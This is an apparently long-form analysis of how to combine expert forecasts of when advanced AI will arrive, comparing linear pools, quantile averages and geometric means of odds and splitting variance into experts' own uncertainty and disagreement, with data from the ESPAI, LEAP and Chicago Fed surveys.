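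Normal curves make the arithmetic easy but are not a good model of opinion about AI. They are symmetric, while real forecasts of arrival are skewed toward late dates. In the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, the late side is twice as long as the early side. Normal curves also put some probability in the past. The 2029 forecaster's curve, for example, has 16% of its probability before 2027. With skewed curves, both kinds of mean move later relative to the median, and long tails have more influence on the result.

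Horizontal methods also have trouble with forecasters who doubt that AGI will ever arrive. Someone who thinks there is only a 60% chance that it ever will has a curve that levels off at 60%, and so has no 75% year. Taylor and Meng note that quantile averaging cannot handle a curve with a flat stretch. The median can, if "never" counts as later than any date and fewer than half the panel gives that answer. The pool can combine these curves because every forecaster has a probability for every year, and the combined curve levels off below 100%.

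### The evidence on probabilities and quantiles

Statisticians have compared the two averages without settling on one. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the pool and the quantile average always have the same mean, and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. In the invented panel, both curves have a mean of 2047, but the standard deviation is 23 years for the pool and 10.8 years for the quantile average. Because the pool is skewed, its median is 2038, nine years before its mean.

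A linear pool can also have several peaks where a quantile average has one. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, points out that the quantile average of normal curves is always normal, whereas a linear pool of the same curves can have more than one peak. Taylor and Meng illustrate this with two normal curves centred three standard deviations apart. The pool has two peaks, one near each expert's central estimate. The quantile average has a single peak midway between them, in a region that both experts think fairly unlikely. If the two experts represent rival theories of how AI will develop, the quantile average describes a compromise that neither theory predicts.

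The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both averages on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the quantile average did better both where the pool was too narrow and where it was too wide. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke 2022) examined 49 studies in which experts gave probability distributions. In 28 of them, a standard test would reject the claim that the quantile average was statistically accurate. Some studies of electricity prices found the quantile average more accurate, and others found the opposite. Much depends on how well calibrated the width of the individual forecasts was.

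Taylor and Meng propose a compromise, averaging along a slanted line between horizontal and vertical, at an angle estimated from past data. This is sensible for forecasts of electricity prices or weekly Covid deaths, where outcomes arrive regularly. AGI will arrive at most once, so there will be no series of past arrivals from which to estimate the angle. One could estimate it from short-term AI forecasts instead, but that assumes that people who misjudge next year's benchmark scores make similar errors about the 2040s.

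### Averaging odds

Both means treat 1% and 0.1% as nearly the same number. The geometric mean of odds is for people who think the difference matters. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. For each year, the method multiplies the forecasters' odds together and takes the nth root:

O(t) = [O₁(t) × O₂(t) × … × Oₙ(t)]^(1/n), where Oᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(t) / [1 − Fᵢ(t)]

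The combined probability is then O(t) / [1 + O(t)]. Adamczewski gives an example with two forecasts of 1% and 10%. Their ordinary average is 5.5% and their geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

The best argument for logarithmic pooling is that an expert who gives something a tiny probability may have a good reason. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining forecasts, gives the example of a monster under one of three beds. One expert has all but ruled out the first bed, another has all but ruled out the second, and each divides the remaining probability evenly. The linear pool gives the third bed about 50%. Logarithmic pooling, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds when there are only two outcomes, gives it 94.6%, which is surely closer to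 what the two experts jointly know. The thesis also reports that logarithmic pooling has typically beaten linear pooling on real data, although linear pooling has often beaten more elaborate methods that overfit.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the opposing argument. It considers someone who knows nothing about the subject, hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and has no idea which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be the one worth trusting, this person's probability should be half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. Here one expert has the right view, whereas in the bedroom example each expert has part of the relevant information. AI forecasters are probably closer to the first case, because they have read much the same papers and draw different conclusions from them.

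Timeline curves also contain extreme probabilities that nobody stated. The normal curve for the panel's 2029 forecaster gives a 1 in 50 million chance that AI has not arrived by 2040. Someone who said "2029, give or take two years" would not bet at those odds, which come from the normal curve's thin tail. The geometric mean of odds still counts them in full. It gives a 96% chance of arrival by 2040, although three of the five forecasters put the chance at 50%, 16% and 5%. The combined forecast's interquartile range is about five years, narrower than that of every forecaster except the most confident one.

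The method fails when any forecaster gives exactly 0% or 100%. A single forecast of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the product zero and the combined probability 0%, whatever the others forecast. A single forecast of 100% has infinite odds, which makes the combined probability 100%. If the panel includes both, the calculation multiplies zero by infinity and has no answer.

ESPAI has many such values. Some respondents typed 0% or 100%, and in nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from one or the other. Ordinary computer arithmetic also biases the result toward 100%, because it can store a number as small as a billionth of a billionth but rounds one minus that number to exactly 1. In the invented panel, it rounds the 2029 forecaster's probability to 1 by 2046, and this alone would make the combined answer 100%, although the 2080 forecaster still gives 9%.

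One remedy is to winsorize the answers, which means replacing extreme values with less extreme ones. Limiting every probability to between 1% and 99% lowers the panel's 2040 figure from 96% to 66%, and limits of 10% and 90% lower it to 53%. The result depends so heavily on the limits that Adamczewski rejects the technique for headline figures. In the ESPAI data, the mean of probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%, as it does for the panel, whose pooled figure for 2040 is also 53%. Averaging probabilities is thus roughly equivalent to capping everyone's confidence at 90%, which is odd for a survey that asks people when something will be 90% likely.

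### Mean and median in ESPAI

Averaging the number of years wasn't a realistic option for ESPAI, because some respondents gave enormous numbers. Among those who estimated how many years it would take for FAOL to become 50% likely (the fixed-probabilities form), the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. For HLMI, the median was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. About 390 people answered the FAOL question in this form, so a single answer of a million years adds about 2,600 years to the mean. The geometric mean of odds was also ruled out, so Adamczewski was left with the mean of the probabilities, which Grace and colleagues had used, and the median.

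The table below compares the published method with Adamczewski's preferred one, using the 2023 data.

| Curve | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the published method puts the 50% year for FAOL at 2110, six years before the published 2116.)

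The most striking difference is in the spread. Adamczewski's curve rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, while the published HLMI curve takes 79 years and the FAOL curve almost eight centuries. For HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations in the survey, Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it. The cause is the same as in the invented panel. In early years most people give low probabilities and a minority gives high ones, which raises the mean but not the median. In late years most people are nearly sure, and the remaining doubters keep the mean below the median.

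The year 2843 shows how strong that second effect can be. The mean probability can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents are still near zero, so the date depends on when the most sceptical respondents' probabilities rise. On the fixed-probabilities form, 15% of respondents thought FAOL would take 500 years or more to become 90% likely. The last stretch of the FAOL curve reflects these respondents' answers and the gamma tails fitted to them, and gives very little information about what most respondents expect.

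But Adamczewski changed both the fitted curves and the average, and also merged tasks with jobs. Changing the fitted curves has almost no effect. The effects of the other two changes can be separated because each question has equal weight in the merged data, so under the published method the merged curve would lie halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves. The next table shows an estimate of that merged curve, made by drawing straight lines between the published points, so its figures may be a few percentage points off.

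| Curve | By 2048 | By 2073 | By 2103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 50% | 62% | 77% |
| FAOL, mean | 18% | 31% | 46% |
| Merged, mean | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Merged, median | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Merging explains nearly all of the change in the central date. The merged mean is already close to 50% in 2073, and switching to the median adds only about three points. At the ends of the curve, switching to the median matters as much as merging. For 2048, merging lowers the HLMI curve's 50% chance to 34%, and the median lowers it further to 20%. For 2103, merging lowers the chance from 77% to 62%, and the median raises it to 80%. Adamczewski's 80% date of 2103 is close to the published HLMI date of 2110 only because these two large changes offset each other.

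The median curve also leaves out much of the disagreement among respondents. It reaches 20% in 2048, but a quarter of respondents put the chance by then below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. It reaches 80% in 2103, for which the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski therefore draws the middle half of the individual curves as a shaded band around the combined one, and is far more confident in this change than in the switch to the median. The band covers only half of the respondents because one covering 95% would fill almost the whole chart.

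### When the answers form two clusters

The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so they have no useful middle value. For 2040 and 2060, Adamczewski found that most respondents give very low probabilities and a small group gives high ones. For 2500, most are nearly certain, but a sizeable minority still gives low probabilities. The HLMI answers are skewed in the same way but never split as sharply.

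The median is unstable when forecasts form two clusters of similar size. Suppose 52 of 100 respondents give a probability near 0% and 48 give one near 100%. If five people move to the second cluster, the median jumps from near 0% to near 100%, while the mean rises only from about 48% to about 53%. A reader who compared the two medians would think expert opinion had reversed.

The mean works better but is easy to misread. A pooled probability of 48% suggests that the group is unsure, when nearly everyone in this example is sure and they contradict one another. The number is reasonable for someone who has to bet and has no idea which cluster to believe, but almost none of the researchers hold that view. An accurate summary gives the size of each cluster, for example "about half think it nearly impossible by 2100 and about half think it nearly certain", and a histogram shows this at a glance.

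Some of the clustering could come from the wording of the question or from the fitted curves, since a gamma curve with a narrow spread rises from almost 0% to almost 100% within a few years. Fitting probably doesn't explain most of it, because respondents on the fixed-probabilities form disagreed enormously about the dates. Someone who puts the 50% year 20 years away and is fairly confident will be near 100% for 2100, while someone who puts it 200 years away will be near 0%.

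### Changing the method between surveys

Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same answer whether one combines the probabilities for a given year or the years for a given probability. He has very low confidence that it is better than the mean, which he calls a reasonable option. That is a weak reason for a choice that lowers the chance of automation by 2048 from about a third to a fifth. The mean is better if the aim is a probability to act on, since it weights each view by how many people hold it. The median fairly describes a typical respondent, provided that the report shows the spread around it.

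The choice of method will soon affect comparisons between survey rounds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, from October 2025, mentions a 2024 round whose results were still to come, and Adamczewski writes that AI Impacts plans to use the new code for future rounds. If a new round reported only the merged median, a comparison with the old headline date would include a 26-year delay, from 2047 to 2073, caused only by the change of method. The code can also reproduce the published method, so AI Impacts could prevent this by running every round through the same method and publishing the old method's dates alongside the new ones at least once.

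## Separating experts' own uncertainty from their disagreement

The pooled range of the five invented forecasters, 2031 to 2058, combines each forecaster's own uncertainty with the disagreement between them, and the range alone doesn't show how much comes from each. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, divides the pool's variance exactly into those two parts.

### The variance of a pool

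The variance of a distribution is the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Variance also equals the average of the squared values minus the square of the mean, which shortens the derivation.

Suppose a pool has n forecasters with equal weight, and forecaster i's curve has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Let T be a year drawn from the curve of a forecaster picked at random. Within forecaster i's curve, the average of T² is σᵢ² + μᵢ², so across the whole pool it is the average of those sums. The pool's mean, M, is the average of the μᵢ. Subtracting M² gives the pool's variance:

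Var(T) = (1/n) Σ σᵢ² + [(1/n) Σ μᵢ² − M²]

The part before the brackets is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures within-expert uncertainty. The part in brackets is the variance of their means, which measures between-expert disagreement. The formula holds for curves of any shape. If the experts have unequal weights, use of weighted averages replaces the plain ones.

The mean of the invented panel is 2047.4, and the table shows what each forecaster contributes.

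| Forecaster's centre | Own variance | Squared distance from 2047.4 | Share of the pool's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4 | 339 | 13% |
| 2033 | 16 | 207 | 8% |
| 2040 | 64 | 55 | 4% |
| 2055 | 225 | 58 | 11% |
| 2080 | 625 | 1,063 | 64% |
| Average | 187 | 344 | |

The pool's variance is 187 + 344 = 531, so its standard deviation is 23 years and disagreement supplies 65% of the variance.

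That share overstates how much narrower the range would be without disagreement, because a range's width scales with the standard deviation, not the variance. Without disagreement, the variance would be 187 and the standard deviation 13.7 years, so disagreement makes the pool about 1.7 times as wide. Where disagreement supplies half of the variance, the factor is 1.4, and where it supplies a fifth, the factor is 1.1. These factors are more useful than the shares for deciding how wide a range to report.

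Disagreement's share of the total variance also depends on how well the experts judge their own uncertainty. If all five forecasters halved their standard deviations, the average variance would fall from 187 to 47 and disagreement's share would rise to 88%, even though their central dates hadn't changed. A high share can therefore mean that the experts are far apart or that each of them is overconfident, and you can't tell which from the share alone.

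### One late forecast

The 2080 forecaster accounts for 64% of the pool's variance, because this person has the widest curve and is furthest from the mean. Without this person, the variance would fall from 531 to 175. If this person's date moved to 2180, the variance would rise to about 3,400 and disagreement would account for 95% of it, even though the other four had not changed their forecasts. The interquartile range would grow much less, from 27 years to 34.

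Real surveys of dates contain far more extreme answers. A single answer of a million years among ESPAI's roughly 390 for FAOL would give the pool a standard deviation of about 50,000 years. Disagreement would then supply nearly all of the variance, and the split would be uninformative about the other respondents. The formula also fails for a forecaster who thinks AI may never automate all labor, because that forecaster has no mean date.

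Quantiles avoid both problems, so they are the better way to report dates. They don't split into the two kinds of spread as neatly as variances do, but a report can still show both. For the invented panel, it could give the range of the experts' medians (2033 to 2055) and a typical expert's own range (2035 to 2045) beside the pooled range.

### The split in LEAP

Most of LEAP's early questions were better suited to the variance formula because they were about quantities on fixed dates, such as the percentage of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. A percentage can't exceed 100, so no single answer can dominate the variance the way a very late date can.

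*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* covers the panel's first three waves, from 2025, with 339 experts. For each question, the researchers fitted a beta or gamma curve to each person's answers and pooled the curves using the panel's weights. They drew random samples from the pool to find its quantiles, and used the law of total variance to split its variance into experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Across all the questions that asked for quantiles, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. A range that ignored disagreement would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4 on a typical question.

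These shares are less certain than the two-digit figures suggest. Variance squares distances from the mean, so it depends heavily on the tails, which come from the fitted curves rather than the panelists. The researchers therefore also publish two summaries that need no fitted curves, the interquartile range of the panelists' medians and the medians of their 25% and 75% quantiles.

One question shows how the summaries compare. LEAP asked what percentage of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 will be in cars that drive without human intervention, at least under limited conditions. The researchers estimated the figure at 0.27% in late 2024.

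| Summary | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Interquartile range of the medians | 10–40% | 3–25% | 5–29% |
| Median 25% and 75% quantiles | 8–35% | 4–20% | 5–20% |
| Pooled interquartile range | 7–46% | 3–25% | 4–31% |
| Disagreement's share of the variance | 47% | 48% | 66% |

The 20% headline omits the rest of the experts' column. A typical expert's own range is 27 points wide, the experts' medians span 30 points, and the pooled range is 39 points wide. The pooled range is narrower than the 57-point sum of the other two because variances add, not widths. The square root of 27² + 30² is about 40, very close to the pooled width.

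Including disagreement raised the top of the experts' range from 35% to 46% but lowered the bottom only from 8% to 7%, because the percentage can't fall below zero. Pooling the invented panel's dates also widened the range unevenly, by four years at the early end and 13 at the late end.

In the public's column, disagreement accounts for a larger share of the variance than it does for the experts because each member of the public gave a narrower range, typically 15 points wide instead of 27. The public's medians were closer together than the experts', spanning 24 points compared with 30. The public may also be more confident than the experts without being more divided in LEAP as a whole, where within-person uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variance in the public's forecasts.

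LEAP's results are mixed on whether disagreement accounts for a larger share of the uncertainty in longer-range forecasts. For work hours assisted by AI, disagreement's share rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that come from AI-discovered drugs, it was 59% for both 2027 and 2030 but 52% for 2040.

### What the experts disagree about

LEAP offers little evidence that much of the disagreement comes from economists doubting what AI company employees believe. It compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals in pairs on 68 forecasts whose answers clearly indicated faster or slower progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed real but modest differences. Even so, replacing a panel's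 economists with industry staff would probably change its spread very little.

Past accuracy doesn't explain much of the variation in forecasts either. Among members of the public whose accuracy the researchers knew from other studies, the correlation between accuracy and the forecast was between −0.2 and 0.27 on every question.

The written explanations suggest that experts read the same evidence differently. One argued that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another thought that progress over about the same period had been "qualitatively immense" and could lead to highly autonomous systems. Neither relied on a fact that the other lacked, so sharing their evidence would probably not bring their views closer.

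In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for outcomes such as annual GDP growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They also estimated how likely rapid progress was. These answers help show whether respondents disagree about the pace of AI, about its economic effects at a given pace, or about both.

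To separate experts' own uncertainty from their disagreement, Karger and colleagues worked out what each person must expect if progress is not rapid. Suppose someone forecasts 2.5% growth overall and 4.5% with rapid progress, which they consider 20% likely. They must expect 2.0% otherwise, because 20% of 4.5 plus 80% of 2.0 is 2.5. The same reasoning gives the variance of their forecast without rapid progress. For 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, that variance came out negative, which means that either the economist's answers were inconsistent or the curves fitted to them were poor. Karger and colleagues dropped these cases, which may slightly exaggerate how unsure economists are, because the inconsistency arises when someone's overall range is too narrow for their other answers.

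They then applied the law of total variance twice, across scenarios and across forecasters. The table regroups their results for economists.

| Outcome | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement about AI's effects | Disagreement about AI's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
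| Labor force participation, 2050 | 60% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2030 | 86% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2050 | 81% | 19% | 0.1% |

Economists' disagreement about growth comes much more from differing views of what capable AI would do to the economy than from differing expectations of how fast AI will progress. Karger and colleagues quote Tom Cunningham, who argued the opposite in 2025.

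The contrast comes partly from how the calculation treats pace. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress adds to the variance only in proportion to the squared gap between the average outcomes with and without rapid progress. Economists expected a small gap, with median growth in 2030 of 3.3% under rapid progress and 2.5% overall. Even if some had put the chance of rapid progress at 0% and the rest at 100%, with the same average chance and the same gap, pace would have supplied only about 5% of the variance in 2030 growth. If they had all thought that rapid progress would bring 20% growth, disagreement about pace would have accounted for most of the variance. Both conclusions could therefore be right, but about different people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the AI industry.

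The scenarios also have problems. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement about effects. By a rough calculation from the medians, this accounts for about 2% of the variance in 2030 growth, too little to change the result. They also note that two people may imagine different capabilities under the label "rapid", but judge from the written explanations that this matters little.

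Both kinds of disagreement together account for only about a fifth of the variance here, compared with half in LEAP. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. The survey prominently displayed decades of GDP growth history, and Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents stayed too close to it. Self-driving taxis and AGI have almost no such history.

For timelines, the Chicago result applies most directly to the step from AGI to transformative AI. Two economists could agree on when AI will surpass people at most tasks and still disagree about whether the economy will then change as it did in the industrial revolution. Forecasts of HLMI or AGI don't capture this disagreement because they concern only what machines can do. Even a range that includes all the disagreement about when AGI will arrive will therefore be too narrow for transformative AI.

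### Splitting an arrival date

Nobody appears to have separated experts' own uncertainty from their disagreement in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. For AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the years by which the median expert sees a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arrival, but not how far apart the experts' own medians are. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also omits this spread for a question about when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each first be worth $10 billion. The groups' median 50% years were close together, at the end of 2032 for experts, 2033 for superforecasters and 2031 for the public, but individual experts could still differ by decades.

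The institute could probably calculate a variance split for its AGI question, because it asked for the date on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. That condition rules out the very distant dates that otherwise make the variance useless. The split would leave out disagreement about whether AGI will arrive this century, so a report would also need to show the range of experts' probabilities that it will.

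For ESPAI, Adamczewski shows disagreement as a band around the combined curve but doesn't compare it with respondents' own uncertainty. The published percentiles allow a rough comparison if one again treats the logarithm of the years as normally distributed, which also keeps huge answers from dominating. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance of HLMI were 5 and 50 years, and this tenfold range can stand for a typical respondent's own uncertainty. For a 50% chance, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years, which gives a measure of disagreement. On these figures, disagreement accounts for about half of the variance for HLMI, much as in LEAP.

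For full automation of labor (FAOL), disagreement accounts for about nine-tenths of the combined uncertainty. The median answers were 40 years for a 10% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance, a 2.5-fold range. The middle 70% of respondents put the 50% year anywhere from 20 to 200 years away, a tenfold range. Respondents seem to have been fairly sure of their own dates, even though those dates differed widely.

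The estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, because the medians for 10% and 90% may come from different people. But the difference between the two questions is large enough to matter for a published range. Including disagreement would widen the range between a 10% and a 90% chance of HLMI from 5–50 years to about 4–110 years. For FAOL, it would widen the range from 40–100 years to about 16–310 years, moving the early end more than two decades closer.

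## When disagreement is a reason for a wider range

Suppose two experts forecast when AGI will arrive. Their forecasts are normal curves centred on 2035 and 2055, both with a standard deviation of 5 years. There are at least three defensible ways to combine these curves into one forecast.

Averaging the quantiles gives a normal curve centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 5 years, the same as each expert's own. Pooling adds the variance of the central dates (10² = 100) to the experts' own variance (5² = 25), so the standard deviation is the square root of 125, or 11.2 years. A statistician could also treat the forecasts as two independent measurements of one date and add their precisions (one divided by the variance). The combined precision is 1/25 + 1/25 = 2/25, so the standard deviation is the square root of 12.5, or 3.5 years.

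| Method | Central year | Standard deviation | Middle half of the probability | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurements | 2045 | 3.5 years | 2043–2047 | 0.2% |
| Quantile average | 2045 | 5 years | 2042–2048 | 2% |
| Pooled distribution | 2045 | 11.2 years | 2035–2055 | 25% |

A report that gave only the central year would look the same in all three cases. But a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2035 would get a probability a hundred times higher from one method than from another.

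The experts' central dates are so far apart that at least one expert is probably overconfident, or they have different events in mind. If both ranges were well calibrated and the experts' errors were independent, the difference between their central dates would have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 years. The actual gap is 20 years, or 2.8 standard deviations, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 200 pairs. If the experts had read the same papers and tended to make the same mistakes, it would be even less likely.

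### Why two experts might differ

The right method for combining expert forecasts depends on why the experts disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give epidemiologists the same advice about combining outbreak models when they can't test the methods against outcomes. Nobody can test a method on past arrivals of AGI, so the advice applies to timelines too.

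| Why the experts differ | What to do with the range | Standard deviation for the two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, noisy judgment | Keep it as wide as a typical expert's own, if the panel is large | 5 years |
| Separate evidence | Narrow it | 3.5 years |
| Rival models, one of which may be right | Widen it to include the disagreement | 11.2 years |
| Different questions | Report two ranges | 5 years around each date |

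Experts who weigh the same evidence can disagree because human judgment is noisy. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between‑expert disagreement*, analysed data on 102 radiologists who each assessed up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The median radiologist changed the diagnosis in 21% of cases. In a second dataset, 13 physicians assessed 300 images of the lower spine twice and changed their minds in 13% of cases. A forecaster who would answer 2035 in March and 2042 in June is noisy in the same way. Averaging cancels such noise, so the disagreement it causes is not a reason for a wider range. Quantile averaging suits this case because it treats every forecast as an imperfect estimate of one correct distribution, as Howerton and colleagues explain.

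But averaging cancels noise well only when the panel is large. If the central dates of n forecasters have a variance of D, the noise left in their average has a variance of about D/(n − 1). With two forecasters that is all of D, or 100, so the total variance is 125 and the standard deviation is 11.2 years, the same as in pooling. The quantile average's 5 years would be right only if many more forecasts were scattered around 2045 in the same way. In a survey of 1,000 people whose central dates have a standard deviation of 15 years, the noise left in the average has a standard deviation of about half a year.

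Noise probably doesn't explain the disagreement about full automation of labor (FAOL). Litvinova and colleagues found that the more experts disagreed about a case, the less confident each of them was, even though none knew what the others had said. ESPAI respondents, by contrast, disagreed more about FAOL than about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but gave much narrower ranges for FAOL in proportion to their dates.

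Experts with separate evidence, by contrast, know more together than any one of them does. Suppose everyone starts out expecting AGI in 2045, but chip supply and algorithm quality could each move the date by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 years. One expert learns that chips will bring the date forward by 5 years and answers 2040. Another learns that algorithms will bring it forward by 3 years and answers 2042. Someone who knew both facts would answer 2037 and be surer than either expert. The range should therefore narrow, and the central date may need to be earlier or later than all of the experts' dates.

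AI forecasters rarely have evidence as separate as this. They read largely the same papers and benchmark results, and in LEAP the professions gave very similar forecasts. Employees who have seen their company's unreleased models may be an exception. The 3.5-year figure also conflicts with its own assumption, because independent measurements with accurately stated uncertainties would seldom be 20 years apart. For 20 years to be a typical gap, each expert's standard deviation would have to be about 14 years. Combining two independent measurements with that standard deviation gives a standard deviation of 10 years, which is close to the pooled figure.

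Two experts may also have rival models of how AI develops. One may think that AI able to do AI research will soon learn to do everything else, while the other may think, as Tadepalli does, that developers will first have to collect data field by field. Someone who can't tell which model is right should keep both experts' dates in the forecast, as pooling does. The quantile average instead gives a 38% chance that AGI arrives within two and a half years of 2045, although each expert puts that chance at 6%.

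Pooling has a weakness here too, because it treats the experts' models as the only possibilities. If the truth lies between them, with AI spreading quickly through some fields and slowly through others, AGI could well arrive around 2045, a date to which the pool assigns a low probability. The dip between the peaks is unreliable when there are only two forecasters, but in a pool of hundreds, other people's forecasts usually fill it.

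If the experts answered different questions, they may not disagree. A report should then give each event its own range, as it should for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).

Real panels contain a mix of all four kinds of disagreement. The round numbers in ESPAI suggest noise, and the gap between its forecasts for tasks and for jobs suggests that respondents were answering different questions. The written explanations in LEAP look most like rival models. A sensible default is to separate the events being forecast, then pool the forecasts for each one. However, statisticians have a serious objection to pooling.

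### Why averages can be too cautious

The objection is that an average of good forecasts is not a good forecast. Suppose two people each receive a signal about a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely beforehand. Each signal is right 80% of the time, and the two signals err independently. Both signals point to yes, so each person puts the chance of yes at 80%, and any average is also 80%. But the chance that both signals are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Given that the signals agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64/0.68, or about 94%.

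Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* describes two doctors, one who studies a patient's scan and another who studies the blood test. Each independently puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Anyone who saw both results would be more confident than that. Satopää proves that when calibrated forecasters have different information, an average that always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts cannot, in practice, use all of that information.

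The same problem affects whole probability curves. Hora (2004) showed in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* that averaging the curves of well-calibrated experts can only make calibration worse. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of different calibrated probabilities is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. The theorem also covers forecasts of when something will happen (*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, 2025).

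Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, give a short proof that pooling calibrated forecasts that differ produces ranges that are too wide. The proof uses the probability that each forecaster gave to an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. If a forecaster is calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts, so a quarter of them fall below 25% and a quarter above 75%. The pool's probability is the average of the experts' probabilities, and it tends toward the middle because one expert's 90% is often averaged with another's 40%. Too few outcomes therefore land in the pool's tails.

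In the example with chips and algorithms, both experts are perfectly calibrated, but over many repetitions the pool's 25%–75% range would contain the true date 75% of the time instead of 50%.

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, calculates the size of the excess. Let V be the average of the experts' own variances and D the variance of their means. The pool's variance is V + D. But disagreement also makes the average forecast more accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the experts' ranges are realistic, the expected squared error of the pool's mean is only V − D, so the pool's variance is too large by 2D. For the chips and algorithms experts, V is 25 and D averages 12.5, so the pool's standard deviation is about 6.1 years, while its typical error is 3.5 years.

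Krüger shows that quantile averaging is also underconfident when the experts' ranges are realistic. But Krüger finds that, under a broad family of scoring rules that includes squared error, the pool scores better than the average of its members' scores, whatever the outcome. The size of the improvement depends only on how much the members disagree.

### Extremizing

One remedy is to push the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. A common formula turns a probability p into

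pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, 80% becomes 94%, the right answer for the two independent signals. On an arrival curve, the formula lowers probabilities below 50% and raises those above it, so the curve becomes steeper and the range narrower. For the experts who answered 2035 and 2055, it would shrink the pool's middle half from 2035–2055 to 2038–2052.

The right value of a depends on how much evidence the experts share. If they all rely on the same evidence, a should be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. Satopää finds that a simple average makes the best use of evidence that everyone shares but underuses evidence that only one forecaster has. A simple average can therefore work well when forecasters rely on very similar evidence, as AI forecasters mostly do.

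Extremizing also assumes that people without evidence would start from 50%. Suppose everyone instead starts with a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, and two experts with separate evidence each raise it to 20%. The correct combined estimate is 36%, but the formula with a = 2 lowers the average from 20% to 6%. Nobody agrees on the starting point for AI timelines, so the right direction to extremize is unknown.

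With enough past forecasts and outcomes, a statistician can estimate the correction instead of guessing it. Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed pool passes the average through a flexible curve fitted to such data. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes this and other nonlinear pools. Estimating the correction, like estimating Taylor and Meng's angle, requires a long series of past outcomes, which doesn't exist for AGI.

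### Overconfident experts

The theorem assumes that each expert is calibrated, and experts often aren't. Hora also showed that an equally weighted average of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than the experts themselves, because their disagreement makes the average wider than their individual curves, which are too narrow. In data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the panel grew from one expert to five or six, and only modestly after that. Gneiting and Ranjan think pooling has succeeded so often in practice partly because real forecasts are frequently too narrow. Winkler and Poses wrote in 1993 that simple averages seem to do as well as or better than fancier methods (quoted in Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*).

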